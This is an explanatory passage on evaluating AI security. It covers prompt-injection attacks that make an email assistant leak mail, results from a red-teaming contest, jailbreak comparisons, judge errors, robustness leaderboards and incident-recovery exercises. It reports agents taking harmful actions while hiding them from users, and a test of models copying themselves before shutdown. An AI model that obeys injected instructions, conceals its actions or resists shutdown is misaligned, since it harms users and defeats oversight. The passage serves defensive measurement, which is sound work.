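The average success rate for single attempts doesn't show how much the rate varies between scenarios. Suppose the average is 5% and the attacker makes 25 attempts in each scenario. If every scenario has a 5% chance per attempt, the attacker can expect to succeed at least once in 72% of scenarios. If half the scenarios have a 10% chance and the rest have none, that falls to 46%. If the attack always works in one scenario in 20 and never works in the others, it is 5% however many attempts the attacker makes. For a fixed attack with independent attempts within each scenario, applying the formula to the average gives the highest possible result.

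Attempts may also not be independent for other reasons. If the software always picks the most likely token, repeating the same email will usually produce the same result. A sensible attacker changes the email after each failure, so later attempts may have a better chance than the first. The company may also notice the attack and block the sender, which makes later attempts less likely to succeed. If the attacker sends one email to 25 employees who all use the same assistant, the results will tend to match, because a message that fools the assistant in one mailbox will often fool it in another.

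The company can avoid most of these assumptions by repeating each scenario. Suppose it runs a scenario n times and the attack succeeds c times. The estimated chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If the attack worked once in ten runs, the estimate for five attempts is 50%, because half of all possible choices of five runs include the successful one. The tester calculates this for each scenario and then takes the average. The method can't give an answer for more attempts than the tester made, and it still leaves out attackers who learn from their failures.

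With five attacks, ten employee tasks, 20 hostile emails for each attack and ten repeats, the company would have 10,000 runs.

### Who decides whether the attack worked

Some of these runs are easy to score. In the forwarding test, a program can check whether the mail arrived at the tester's address. But when an attack is meant to make the assistant summarize another email wrongly, someone has to read the summary. Few companies will pay people to read thousands of summaries, so testers often use a second language model as a judge.

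The judge also needs to be tested. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of a judge that classifies how a model responds to harmful and harmless requests. Three people independently labelled 600 responses, and Reflection AI measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance. Alpha was 0.6 with the full set of labels and 0.8 when outright refusals and answers that help with something else instead were combined into one label. The judge's alpha against the majority human label was also 0.8, and the judge chose that label in 91.5% of cases.

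That is about as good as the people were with each other, but it may not be good enough when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose 50 of the company's 10,000 runs are real successes, a rate of 0.5%. The judge catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the failures. It will report 45 real successes and 199 false ones, for a measured rate of 2.4%, almost five times the true one. If the tester knows the share of successes the judge catches (s) and the share of failures it wrongly flags (f), they can correct the result:

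true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

Here the corrected rate is (2.44% − 2%) / (90% − 2%), or 0.5%. At such low rates, a small error in f makes the corrected rate unreliable. If f is really 2.4%, almost all the flagged runs are false alarms. It is safer for a person to read all 244 flagged transcripts, plus a random sample of the others to estimate how many successes the judge missed.

The threshold for counting an attack as successful also affects the measured success rate. In Gray Swan's contest, a language model scored the agent's final response from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and an attack had to score above 7 on each to succeed. Dziemian and colleagues based this threshold on earlier contests and didn't tune it on the new data. A tester who uses such a scale should recalculate the success rate with the threshold one point higher and one point lower. If the rate changes a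 lot, the result depends heavily on the judge.

Automatic checks of actions make fewer mistakes of this kind, but they can measure the wrong thing. In a set of 40 hacking exercises, an agent passes if it submits a hidden code. CAISI identified three cases in which GPT-5 found the answer online and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. A program that checks only the code would count all four as passes. In the forwarding test, a check for one tool might miss an assistant that leaked the same mail another way.

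Testers also have to decide what counts as success. Gray Swan's contest normally counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its answer to the user. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and gave no sign of it in about 53% of those, which gives the published success rate of 8.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 gave no sign in only 24% of the attempts where it took the harmful action, so its published rate of 0.5% implies that it took the action in about 2% of all attempts. The email company has lost the data whether or not the assistant mentions forwarding it, so the company should count every harmful action and report separately how many were hidden.

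*The Attacker Moves Second* used different success criteria for human and automated attacks. A human attacker succeeded only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's, while an automated attack succeeded if the agent completed the attacker's task, whether or not it completed the user's. Comparing the two results directly would therefore underrate the human attackers.

### What 272,000 attempts measured

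A single "attack success rate" can leave out a lot, as the contest results show. The 464 participants, competing for $40,000 in prizes, attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. Agents used tools such as email or shopping services in 18 scenarios, worked on code in 15, and operated a computer through its screen in eight. After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues had 271,588 attempts. Participants submitted 67,634 of these for judging, and 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against every model.

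The overall success rate is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit, so they could leave out obvious failures. Dziemian and colleagues base their published success rates on attempts.

The highest and lowest rates for individual models belonged to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Developers have since released newer models, but the two are useful for comparing the measures:

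| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful share of attempts | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 37 of 37 | 13 of 37 |
| Success rate of 2,679 attacks collected from the contest | 45% | 2.5% |

Claude Opus 4.5 was 17 times as hard to hijack when measured by attempts, but the difference was less than threefold when measured by the number of scenarios in which an attacker eventually succeeded. The second measure, which leaves out four scenarios from a trial round, is more useful to the company if a determined attacker can keep trying.

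The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 provide another check on independence. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on it, or about 324 per scenario if they spread them evenly. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, at least one should have succeeded in about 80% of the scenarios, or 30 of the 37, but this happened in only 13. Participants probably didn't spread their attempts evenly, but the gap is large enough to suggest that some scenarios were much harder than others.

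The attacks in the last row had all worked on at least one model, and most came from models that were easy to hijack. An attack's success on other models depended heavily on which model it came from. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on all the other models, while none of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. If the company developed its attacks on a free model to save money and then tried them on a stronger assistant, it could easily measure a 0% success rate and learn almost nothing from the test.

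An attack that succeeded once didn't always succeed again on the same model. Among the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the successful attacks worked on a second run. The company should therefore repeat each successful attack several times before and after changing the assistant. Otherwise it may credit the change with stopping an attack that would have failed on that run anyway.

The skill of the participants also affected the results. One person wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The measured rates would probably have been lower without that person. Dziemian and colleagues give the success rate for tool-using agents as 4.82%, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. The interval is narrow because there were so many attempts, but a contest with different people could easily produce a figure outside it, since a small group of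 skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. NIST makes a related point in its report AI 800-3, arguing that evaluators of language models should state the statistical model behind their analysis.

Most of the models ran with "thinking" (extra reasoning before an answer) turned off, to make the comparison fair to models without it. When Dziemian and colleagues tried the collected attacks on Kimi K2 in both modes, 35% succeeded without thinking and 30% with it. One model isn't enough to establish a general rule, so the company should test with the settings its employees will use.

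### CAISI's later work

CAISI helped design the analysis of the contest and receives the attack data for its own evaluations. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that contests can measure how well defences stand up to people who keep inventing attacks, and that fixed benchmarks measure this badly. Reflection AI lists tests by Gray Swan, including one in the same contest series, among the outside checks on its Beam model in November 2026.

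CAISI also tests hijacking when it evaluates individual models. In September 2025, NIST reported that agents based on R1-0528, the most secure model it tested from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were on average 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow malicious instructions. Readers need the underlying rates to interpret this ratio. Rates of 6% versus 0.5% and 96% versus 8% would both give a ratio of 12, but only the 96% rate would make an agent useless for reading outside email.

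The 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, is more cautious. CAISI describes the model as "potentially more robust" against hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) it had evaluated. It adds that people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards. This is a serious misuse risk, but it matters less for the email assistant because the company running it has no reason to remove protections from its own software.

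### Incapable agents and complete products

An assistant could avoid being hijacked through email by ignoring every email, so tests of agents also need to measure how often the agent completes its user's task when there is no attack. This is the equivalent of clean accuracy, and AgentDojo measures it. Reflection AI reports both safety and usefulness for Beam, which in the company's own safety tests refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones.

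An agent can also score well because it isn't capable enough to do what the attacker wants. In a Reflection AI test of whether models would copy themselves elsewhere before a shutdown, several models scored zero because they hadn't noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work. Something similar could happen with the ransom task, which takes several steps. If an assistant sends the files to the attacker but forgets the ransom note, the attack is scored as a failure even though the attacker has the files. The tester should record how far each attack got, and repeat the test when the provider upgrades the model.

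More capable models aren't necessarily easier or harder to hijack. Across the models in Gray Swan's contest, the correlation between attack success and scores on a difficult science test was −0.31, too weak to be statistically significant. The developer and its training methods seemed to matter more.

The program around the model also affects the result. Reflection AI says the scores in its hacking tests depend as much on the tools, the instructions and the number of steps as on the model. A published success rate for the email assistant's underlying model is only a starting point, because the company has written its own system prompt and chosen its own tools. OpenAI says its work with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute has included testing complete products for security problems.

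The company can also restrict what a hijacked assistant can do. NIST's notice on agent security in the Federal Register (2026) mentions least privilege, an old security rule that gives each program only the access it needs. For example, the company might let the assistant forward mail only internally, or only after an employee approves it. The company should run the forwarding test without this control to measure how often the model follows the attacker's instructions, then with it to measure how often mail still leaves the company. If the control is employee approval, the second figure depends on how often employees approve requests without reading them, which the company can measure only by including employees in the test.

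## Comparing results across models, laboratories and vendors

Suppose two vendors offer the transport department a road-sign classifier. One reports 61% accuracy under attack and the other 70%. These figures may not be comparable, so the product with 70% isn't necessarily more secure. Vassilev and colleagues describe results from papers on adversarial machine learning as "routinely incomparable", because the papers don't rely on the same assumptions and methods. They attribute this to a lack of reliable benchmarks for evaluating defences against evasion and poisoning, and add that researchers often test new defences less rigorously because trying to break them is slow and difficult.

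Research papers at least describe their methods. A vendor's brochure may give only the percentage.

### Reproducible, comparable and valid results

A result is reproducible if rerunning the test gives the same number. Two results are comparable if the tests measured the same thing. A result is valid if it measures what the tester says it measures.

Suppose both vendors run FGSM with an L∞ budget of 2/255 on the same 1,000 pictures, and each vendor's score stays the same when it repeats the test. The results are reproducible, and they are comparable because the attack and pictures are the same. But they don't validly measure how the classifiers would handle a skilled attacker, who would use a stronger attack or a sticker.

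Dioptra helps make results reproducible, mainly through its snapshots. NIST's taxonomy helps make them partly comparable, because two testers can use it to describe the attacker's goal, access and knowledge in the same words, but its codes don't include a budget, a number of attempts or a scoring method. Validity depends on the tester's choices, which neither tool checks.

### What two tests must have in common

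Before setting two numbers side by side, a buyer should check that the tests match on seven points:

- The threat model. One attacker may have a full copy of the model while another sees only its labels, and a vendor could describe either test as evasion.
- The budget. For pictures, this includes the distance measure. For a language model, it includes the length and number of hostile messages.
- The attack code and the effort. This covers the library and its version, the number of steps and restarts, and the hours that a person spent adapting the attack.
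- The data. Photographs of clean signs in daylight are easier than photographs of dirty ones at dusk.
- The judge, whether a person or a program.
- The success criterion. Reading "stop" as "give way" is a success for the attacker under one rule and not under another.
- The unit of counting. The same system can have very different rates per email, per scenario and per attacker.

Using identical attack code isn't always fair, because an attack written for one defence may be useless against another. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) says that testers comparing language models should always score the outputs with the same criteria and graders, but can vary the prompts and settings if the aim is to find the best that each model can do. The document is from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK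 and the EU. It doesn't cover red-team testing, but the same reasoning suits attacks. The department could let its tester design a different attack for each classifier while fixing the budget, the pictures, the scoring and the working time, for example at five days per product.

### Two vendors with the same code and the same rate

Suppose two companies sell email assistants, and both report an attack success rate of 20% for NISTAML.039, the attack that makes an assistant leak mail. Their tests were as follows:

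| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 100 | 100 |
| Emails per scenario | 50, written to fool this assistant | 1, from an old public collection |
| What counts as success | Mail leaves the mailbox | Mail leaves the mailbox and the assistant doesn't mention it |
| Unit of counting | Scenarios with at least one success | Emails that succeeded |
| Successes | 20 of 100 scenarios | 20 of 100 emails |
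| Reported rate | 20% | 20% |

Suppose A's records show that 25 of its 5,000 emails succeeded, a rate of 0.5% per email, or one-fortieth of B's. B's records also include 15 other cases in which the assistant forwarded the mail but told the user. Counting those raises B's rate to 35%, or 70 times A's. The difference is probably even larger, because A's testers wrote new attacks and B's used old public ones.

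A buyer who saw only the code and the rate would think the products were equally secure. Both vendors could have run their tests in Dioptra and could reproduce the 20% rate.

### When attack success rates can be compared

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an attack success rate as an estimate of the probability that an attacker working under stated conditions achieves a goal drawn from a stated population of goals. They argue that rates can be compared only if it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities ("conceptual coherence") and each rate accurately measures its own probability ("measurement validity"). They liken a breach of conceptual coherence to a medical trial that compares three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another, a flaw that enrolling more patients would not fix.

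In a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on the language model Llama 2 13B Chat, Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 89% and GCG had 31%. Generation Exploitation tries 49 settings for how the model picks its words and collects eight responses with each, or 392 responses per harmful request. A scoring program then selects the most promising response to be judged. GCG spends 500 steps searching for a string of characters to add to the request, but the researchers then collected only one response. A request with a 1% chance of working each time would have a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

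Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 attempts as well, using the strings it produces during its search. Giving both methods the same computing time would also be reasonable, since GCG's search also takes computation.

They then collected 49 responses per request with each of the 49 settings. With nearly every setting, a single response succeeded about 20% of the time on average. Raising the temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random, increased the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts. At higher temperatures, many requests that had almost never worked gained a small chance of working on each attempt, and therefore a large chance of working at least once in 49.

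Repeating a request without any jailbreak gives testers a useful baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B Chat 160 such requests, 50 times each at a high temperature, and at least one attempt succeeded for 83% of them. In an earlier study that allowed about 50 attempts, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a tester who reports a sophisticated attack should show that it beats simple repetition.

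Some rates fail the validity condition because the requests aren't harmful. The 160 requests included a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests about political activities with OpenAI's policy. They found that answering one would clearly violate the policy, answering two would clearly be acceptable, and the other seven were borderline. A model that sensibly answers such questions gets a worse safety score.

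An automated judge can also favour one system over another. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. These rates would result if the judge caught 76% of real successes and wrongly flagged 16% of failures on the first system, but caught 90% and wrongly flagged 30% on the second. Such bias occurs in practice. In one study, two judges often mistook a harmless type of response for a harmful one, and the problem was common only with Anthropic's Claude 2.1. Testers should therefore measure the judge's errors separately for each product and each type of attack.

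The experiments used old models, but the arithmetic also applies to new ones. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that many red-team exercises aren't meant to produce measurements. If a tester finds one email that empties a mailbox, the company needs to know about it whatever the success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues also found that many studies define their rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code. Readers usually can't correct this without a log of every attempt, which is a good reason for the email company to save its transcripts.

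### What RobustBench compares

For image classifiers, RobustBench meets most of these conditions. It is a public leaderboard that ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, with fixed pictures and budgets. According to Bunzel, the newest entry in July 2026 dated from 2024. The leading models in all four tracks used MeanSparse, a method that damps small variations in a trained network's internal values:

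| Track | Budget | Clean accuracy of the leader | Robust accuracy of the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | L∞, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

Using a fixed attack matters even for a single model. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) also reports a test of the leading CIFAR-10 L∞ model with 50 steps of PGD, which left 78.2% accuracy. A vendor who quoted that figure would appear to be three points ahead of the same model's leaderboard entry. On ImageNet, the leading model kept 61.8% accuracy under PGD but 62.1% under AutoAttack, which should be the stronger attack. The clean accuracies also differ slightly, so the two tests probably used different images.

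RobustBench keeps its results comparable partly by excluding defences that AutoAttack, its standard set of attacks, can't test properly, such as those that give the attacker no usable gradient. AutoAttack still sometimes overestimates a model's robustness, so the leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. In a 2024 version, one model had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, 71.28%, but images made to fool a related model reduced that to 64.20%, which put it in twelfth place. RobustBench invites people to submit better attacks, so its scores can fall over time.

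The threat model covers only tiny changes made by an attacker with a full copy of the model, not stickers or cropping. Scores may not carry over to another distance measure. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten of the CIFAR-10 models with several measures and reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points. The exact figure may be off, because the paper lists one model's robust accuracy as 64.58%, which is the score of a larger model, instead of 60.73%.

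The department is unlikely to find its vendors on the leaderboard, but it can use the same approach by testing both products on the same set of road signs, with the same limit on stickers.

### The accuracy-robustness trade-off

A defence that improves robust accuracy usually reduces clean accuracy. Suppose the shape of a sign is enough to identify 90% of signs, and an attacker can't change it within the budget. Hundreds of faint colour differences together identify 99%, but an attacker can reverse them all with a tiny change to each pixel. A model that relies on the colours has a clean accuracy of 99% and a robust accuracy near zero, while one that relies on the shape scores 90% on both. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued mathematically in 2019 that this kind of trade-off is inherent and not just a result of poor training. Other researchers think that better training or a different definition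 of robustness can largely remove it.

On the evidence so far, the trade-off has shrunk but not disappeared. Bunzel found that the average clean accuracy of defended ImageNet models rose from 63% for those published in 2019 to 77% for those published in 2024. Among 184 defended models, only a few had higher clean accuracy than a similar undefended one, and none by more than half a point. Where Bunzel could compare models with exactly the same design, the defended ones lost an average of 4 points on CIFAR-10 with the L2 budget, 8 points on CIFAR-10 with the L∞ budget, and 14 points on CIFAR-100. The comparisons between merely similar designs are less reliable. For the leading CIFAR-100 model, for example, the undefended score appears to come from CIFAR-10, a much easier test.

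Vassilev and colleagues want researchers to plot both kinds of accuracy on one chart. If another model is better on one measure and no worse on the other, there is no reason on these measures to choose the inferior one. The models that remain make up the "Pareto front". These are real results for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 93.6% | 75.3% |
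| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| MixedNUTS (a robust and an ordinary classifier combined) | 95.2% | 69.7% |
| Undefended WideResNet-28-10 | 94.8% | 0% |

MeanSparse beats RaWideResNet on both measures, and MixedNUTS beats the undefended model on both. Neither MeanSparse nor MixedNUTS beats the other on both. If all errors count equally, MixedNUTS does better than MeanSparse unless more than about 22% of the pictures are under attack. The best undefended CIFAR-10 models have 99.5% clean accuracy, so none of these models would beat them on both measures. A buyer who expects no attacks should choose one of those undefended models.

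A two-axis chart also prevents a vendor from advertising only the better number. Vassilev and colleagues would include other qualities, such as fairness and privacy, but acknowledge that this makes testing more expensive and the results harder to rank.

### NIST's newer guidance on evaluation

NIST has published several documents on evaluation since the 2025 taxonomy, mostly about language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft on choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The international network drew partly on this draft for its advice on comparability.

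In August 2026, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presented another draft, AI 200-2, with a four-stage method for building an assessment from an organization's own goals. The method could suit the transport department, since no public benchmark covers its stickers. It could also make results harder to compare, because two organizations with different goals will build different tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) introduces a November draft on a separate question, how much AI improves what people can do.

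NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3, February 2026) is the most useful of these for comparing results. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The same distinction applies to attacks. Suppose the email company runs 40 scenarios 50 times each, and half of the 2,000 runs succeed. If the attack always works in 20 scenarios and never works in the other 20, a rerun will give exactly 50% again. A different set of 40 scenarios might give a different rate, and the 95% interval for the success rate across similar scenarios is about 35% to 65%. If instead every scenario has a 50% chance on each run, that interval is only 48% to 52%.

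The distinction between doing better on the test pictures and doing better on new ones also matters for leaderboards. In the 2024 version of RobustBench, the top two CIFAR-10 models scored 71.07% and 70.69%, a difference of 38 pictures in 10,000. The leader was certainly better on those pictures. But suppose there were 1,000 pictures that only one of the two models got right, 519 for the leader and 481 for the other. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about 62, so the leader might not do better on new pictures.

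NIST also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each language model's ability and each question's difficulty together. On data from 22 language models, this method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, though it needs more assumptions. It could work well for attack tests because some scenarios are much harder than others.

NIST began offering a common test in July 2026 through its AI Technology Evaluation programme. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST provides common data, metrics and scoring, and hides the data from developers so that it can't end up in a model's training set. The programme grades performance in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*) but doesn't yet offer a security test. TrojAI, with its hidden test models, is a precedent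 for such a test.

### Reference models, round-robin tests and stated uncertainty

Metrology, the science of measurement, has standard ways of checking whether laboratories' results agree. NIST sells materials such as steel and peanut butter with a certified composition, so that laboratories can check their instruments against known values.

A reference model would do the same for attacks. The certified MNIST model described earlier is a good candidate because its robust accuracy must be between 93.32% and 93.96%. A laboratory that measures 97% is using too weak an attack, and one that measures 92% has made a mistake, such as exceeding the budget. The check would be less precise for larger images, where the gap between the accuracy measured under attack and the accuracy guaranteed by proof is usually much wider.

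In a round-robin test, several laboratories measure the same item independently. Suppose five laboratories test one classifier's accuracy under attack and report 60%, 61%, 62%, 63% and 71%, and each gets within 0.3 points of its own figure when it repeats the test. The standard deviation between laboratories is 4.4 points, so each laboratory's repeat runs greatly understate the uncertainty. The best estimate is 60%, provided that the laboratory reporting it stayed within the attack budget, because every result is an upper limit on the classifier's accuracy under attack. In a chemistry round-robin, by contrast, an analyst might look for a fault in the 71% result and average the others. The laboratories testing the classifier could also pool their results image by image, which might give an even lower figure.

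AttackBench made a similar comparison between attack libraries, but one team ran all the tests. NIST lists joint work between the UK and US AI institutes, which is useful but doesn't show whether the institutes would have got the same answer separately.

A laboratory should state the uncertainty from its sample of pictures as an interval, and add that the true robust accuracy may be lower because the interval doesn't account for the possibility that the attack used in the test was weak. In its report on ARIA 0.1, a pilot evaluation of AI systems, NIST lists better treatment of measurement uncertainty among its plans.

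### Who uses Dioptra

Dioptra could make round-robin tests easier, because a laboratory could send others its plugin, entrypoint and pictures instead of a written description. There is little public evidence that laboratories do this. NIST's *Dioptra Test Platform*, the official record of version 1.0, lists 15 authors, 11 from MITRE and four from NIST. In November 2024, NIST's Dioptra repository had 225 stars, which users give to projects that interest them, and 33 forks, which are copies that others can modify. JARVIS-Tools, NIST's software for materials science, had 309 stars and 125 forks. These counts are two years old and measure interest more than use.

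Published studies that used Dioptra to run attacks are hard to find. This is only weak evidence of low use, since companies and agencies rarely publish internal tests, and researchers don't always name the software they used to run their experiments.

Dioptra can benefit the department even if few others use it. The department can write one entrypoint, run it on both vendors' classifiers in separate installations, and compare the results without relying on either vendor's report.

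### A minimum reporting list

A report on an attack test should contain at least the following items. The example entries are for one of the road-sign classifiers.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Version 3.2, with a checksum of the model file |
| Threat model | Evasion (NISTAML.022, March 2025 edition); the attacker has a full copy of the model and wants any wrong label |
| Budget | Two black or white stickers, added digitally, covering at most 10% of the sign |
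| Data | One photograph each of 1,000 signs, taken by the department and never given to the vendor |
| Attack | Library and version, loss function, 100 steps, ten random starts |
| Effort | Five working days adapting the attack to the product's defences, with notes on what failed |
| Success criterion and judge | Any label except the correct one, checked by a program; for a language model judge, its error rates on this product |
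| Unit of counting | One sign, which the attacker wins if any attempt succeeds |
| Counts | 1,000 signs, 980 correct before the attack, 610 correct after it |
| Result | Clean accuracy 98%, robust accuracy at most 61% (95% sampling interval for this attack 58% to 64%) |
| Checks on the attack | Accuracy at larger budgets, results from a second library, and the score on a reference model |
| Attacks not tested | Targeted poisoning (NISTAML.024), with the reason |
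| Records | Who ran the test, the Dioptra version and entrypoint snapshot, and the label for every picture |

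## Testing resilience and using the results in a risk decision

A report that covers every item on the reporting list gives the department a good idea of how often an attack works, but not of how long the damage lasts. Robust accuracy measures only resistance to the attack. Resilience also requires the system to degrade safely and return to normal function, which depends on the department's monitoring, staff and vendor as well as the model.

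A product with lower robust accuracy can do less damage if its errors are caught sooner. Suppose the department's buses use the classifier to read speed limits, about 160 buses pass each sign every day, and somebody puts stickers on 100 signs. Product A misreads 20 of the signs, but nobody is checking for errors, and they go unnoticed for a month. That makes 20 × 160 × 30 = 96,000 misreadings. Product B misreads 45 of the signs, but staff notice and switch it off after a day, which makes 45 × 160 = 7,200 misreadings.

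### What a resilience test measures

In addition to accuracy, the department would record:

- Time to detect, from the first wrong label until a person knows about it.
- Behaviour while degraded, meaning what the buses do between the attack and the repair.
- The fallback, which may be a person or a simpler system: how long the switch takes and how well the fallback performs.
- Time to restore, from the start of the attack until the classifier is back in service.
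- Strength of the repair, which is the repaired model's robust accuracy against the old attack and against a new one designed for it.

Adversarial examples are hard to detect. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that detecting them is equivalent to classifying them correctly, so a detector that uses the same picture may well fail too. The department has a better chance of detecting an attack if it compares the label with something the sticker can't change, such as the city's map of permanent signs.

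The vendor and the department also need to agree in advance on how to divide the work, because the vendor controls the model and the department controls the buses. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarizes a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 people. Its topics for future work include monitoring, collecting evidence, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. NIST also plans to update its general guidelines on incident response.

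### A recovery exercise for the road-sign classifier

The times and results in this example are made up. The classifier sets a bus's maximum speed, and the fallback is to take speed limits from the city's map. The department runs the exercise on a closed road, where a bus with a trained driver passes the sign every nine minutes. The control room staff don't know the date of the exercise.

| Time since the start | Event |
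|---|---|
| 0 | A tester puts a sticker from the white-box test on a 30 km/h sign, and the bus reads it as 80 |
| 6 hours | After 40 misreadings, monitoring software alerts the control room that the label disagrees with the map |
| 6 hours 30 minutes | After three more misreadings, staff switch to the map |
| 8 hours | A crew removes the sticker |
| 7 days | The vendor delivers a retrained model |
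| 9 days | The department rejects it |
| 14 days | The vendor delivers a second model |
| 16 days | The second model passes, and the department puts it into service |

The time to detect was 6 hours, and the time to restore was 16 days. The crew ended this attack within 8 hours, but the department kept the classifier off because anyone could have put up another sticker.

During those 16 days, the map gave the right limit for 96% of the signs on a test route. It had none of the temporary limits at roadworks, so drivers had to spot those themselves. The department should report results for permanent and temporary signs separately, because this gap isn't visible in the overall figure.

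The monitoring software could have raised the alarm sooner, within about 45 minutes, by alerting staff after five misreadings. But the classifier also misreads about 2% of ordinary signs, so an alert at every disagreement would produce around 2,000 false alarms per 100,000 readings, and staff would soon ignore them.

The vendor had trained the first replacement model on pictures of the original stickers. Its accuracy against those stickers was 92%, up from 55% for the old model. When the tester designed new stickers for the replacement, accuracy fell to 58%, so the vendor had mostly taught it to recognize the old stickers. The second replacement scored 81% against stickers designed for it, above the 80% the department had decided beforehand to require. Its clean accuracy was 95%, down from 98%.

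One exercise gives only one detection time. The department should repeat it at night and at weekends, with different attacks, and report the slowest result as well as the average.

### What Dioptra can record

Dioptra can handle the parts of this test that run on saved pictures. The department can run the old workflow on each repaired model, measure how often the monitoring software detects altered signs, and count its false alarms. If the map is available as a file, a plugin can also measure the map's accuracy.

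Only an exercise on the whole system shows whether the alert reaches someone who acts on it, whether drivers notice a wrong limit, and how long it takes to update every bus, including those in the garage. A tester could post the 6 hours to Dioptra as a metric, but the figure would come from the control room's log, and rerunning the job would repeat it without testing anything.

The email company could run a similar exercise with dummy accounts. It would send a hostile message, time how long staff take to notice the leaked mail, and check whether they can switch off forwarding without shutting down the whole assistant.

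### One result and two decisions

Suppose the original classifier read 980 of 1,000 signs correctly before the attack and 550 after it, with two stickers covering at most 10% of each sign. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 55%. Vassilev and colleagues set no risk tolerance and deliberately do not address how organizations should decide whether to use a system given such evidence. The department also has to consider the likelihood of an attack, its consequences, and the controls already in place.

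The attack works on 430 of the 980 signs the model normally reads correctly, or 44%. This success rate is one part of the likelihood. The department also has to estimate how often somebody will try the attack. Suppose it expects 50 stickered signs a year.

| | Inventory of signs | Speed limiter on buses |
|---|---|---|
| Stickered signs a year | 50 | 50 |
| Signs misread | 22 | 22 |
| Dangerous misreadings | None | A quarter of the signs, each misread 43 times before the switch to the map |
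| Existing control | A clerk catches 90% of wrong entries | The driver notices 95% of wrong limits |
| What remains each year | About 2 wrong entries | About 12 occasions when a bus may go too fast |
| Decision | Accept | Reject as it stands |

For the inventory, a wrong entry might lead to a wasted visit to a sign. If the city has 20,000 signs, the classifier's ordinary errors produce about 400 wrong entries before the clerk's check, far more than the attacks do. The second replacement model would be a worse choice here because its clean accuracy is 3 percentage points lower. It would add about 600 wrong entries a year while preventing fewer than 22.

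For the speed limiter, one of the 12 occasions could kill someone. The estimate of 50 stickers a year is a guess, so the department should check whether a different guess would change either decision. With five stickers a year, the speed limiter would still face about one dangerous occasion. With 500, the inventory would have about 22 wrong entries left, so neither decision would change.

The calculation also assumes that attackers choose signs at random. An attacker with a copy of the model could find out beforehand which signs it can misread as a higher limit and attack only those. All 50 stickers might then be dangerous, which would raise the estimate from 12 occasions to about 108.

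Faster detection reduces the risk without any change in robust accuracy. If the alert came after five misreadings and three more happened before the switch, the 12 occasions would fall to about two. The department could reduce the risk more by changing the design so that the classifier can lower the map's limit but never raise it. Misreading a 30 as an 80 would then have no effect. The remaining danger would mostly be at roadworks, where the temporary limit is lower than the one on the map.

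That raises the question of whether the buses need a classifier. Nextgov's *NIST promotes testbed to address threats targeting ML systems*, a report on Dioptra's first showing in 2022, describes a risk assessment process in which NIST asks whether the product needs AI. If roadworks crews entered temporary limits in the map, the department might not need to buy anything.

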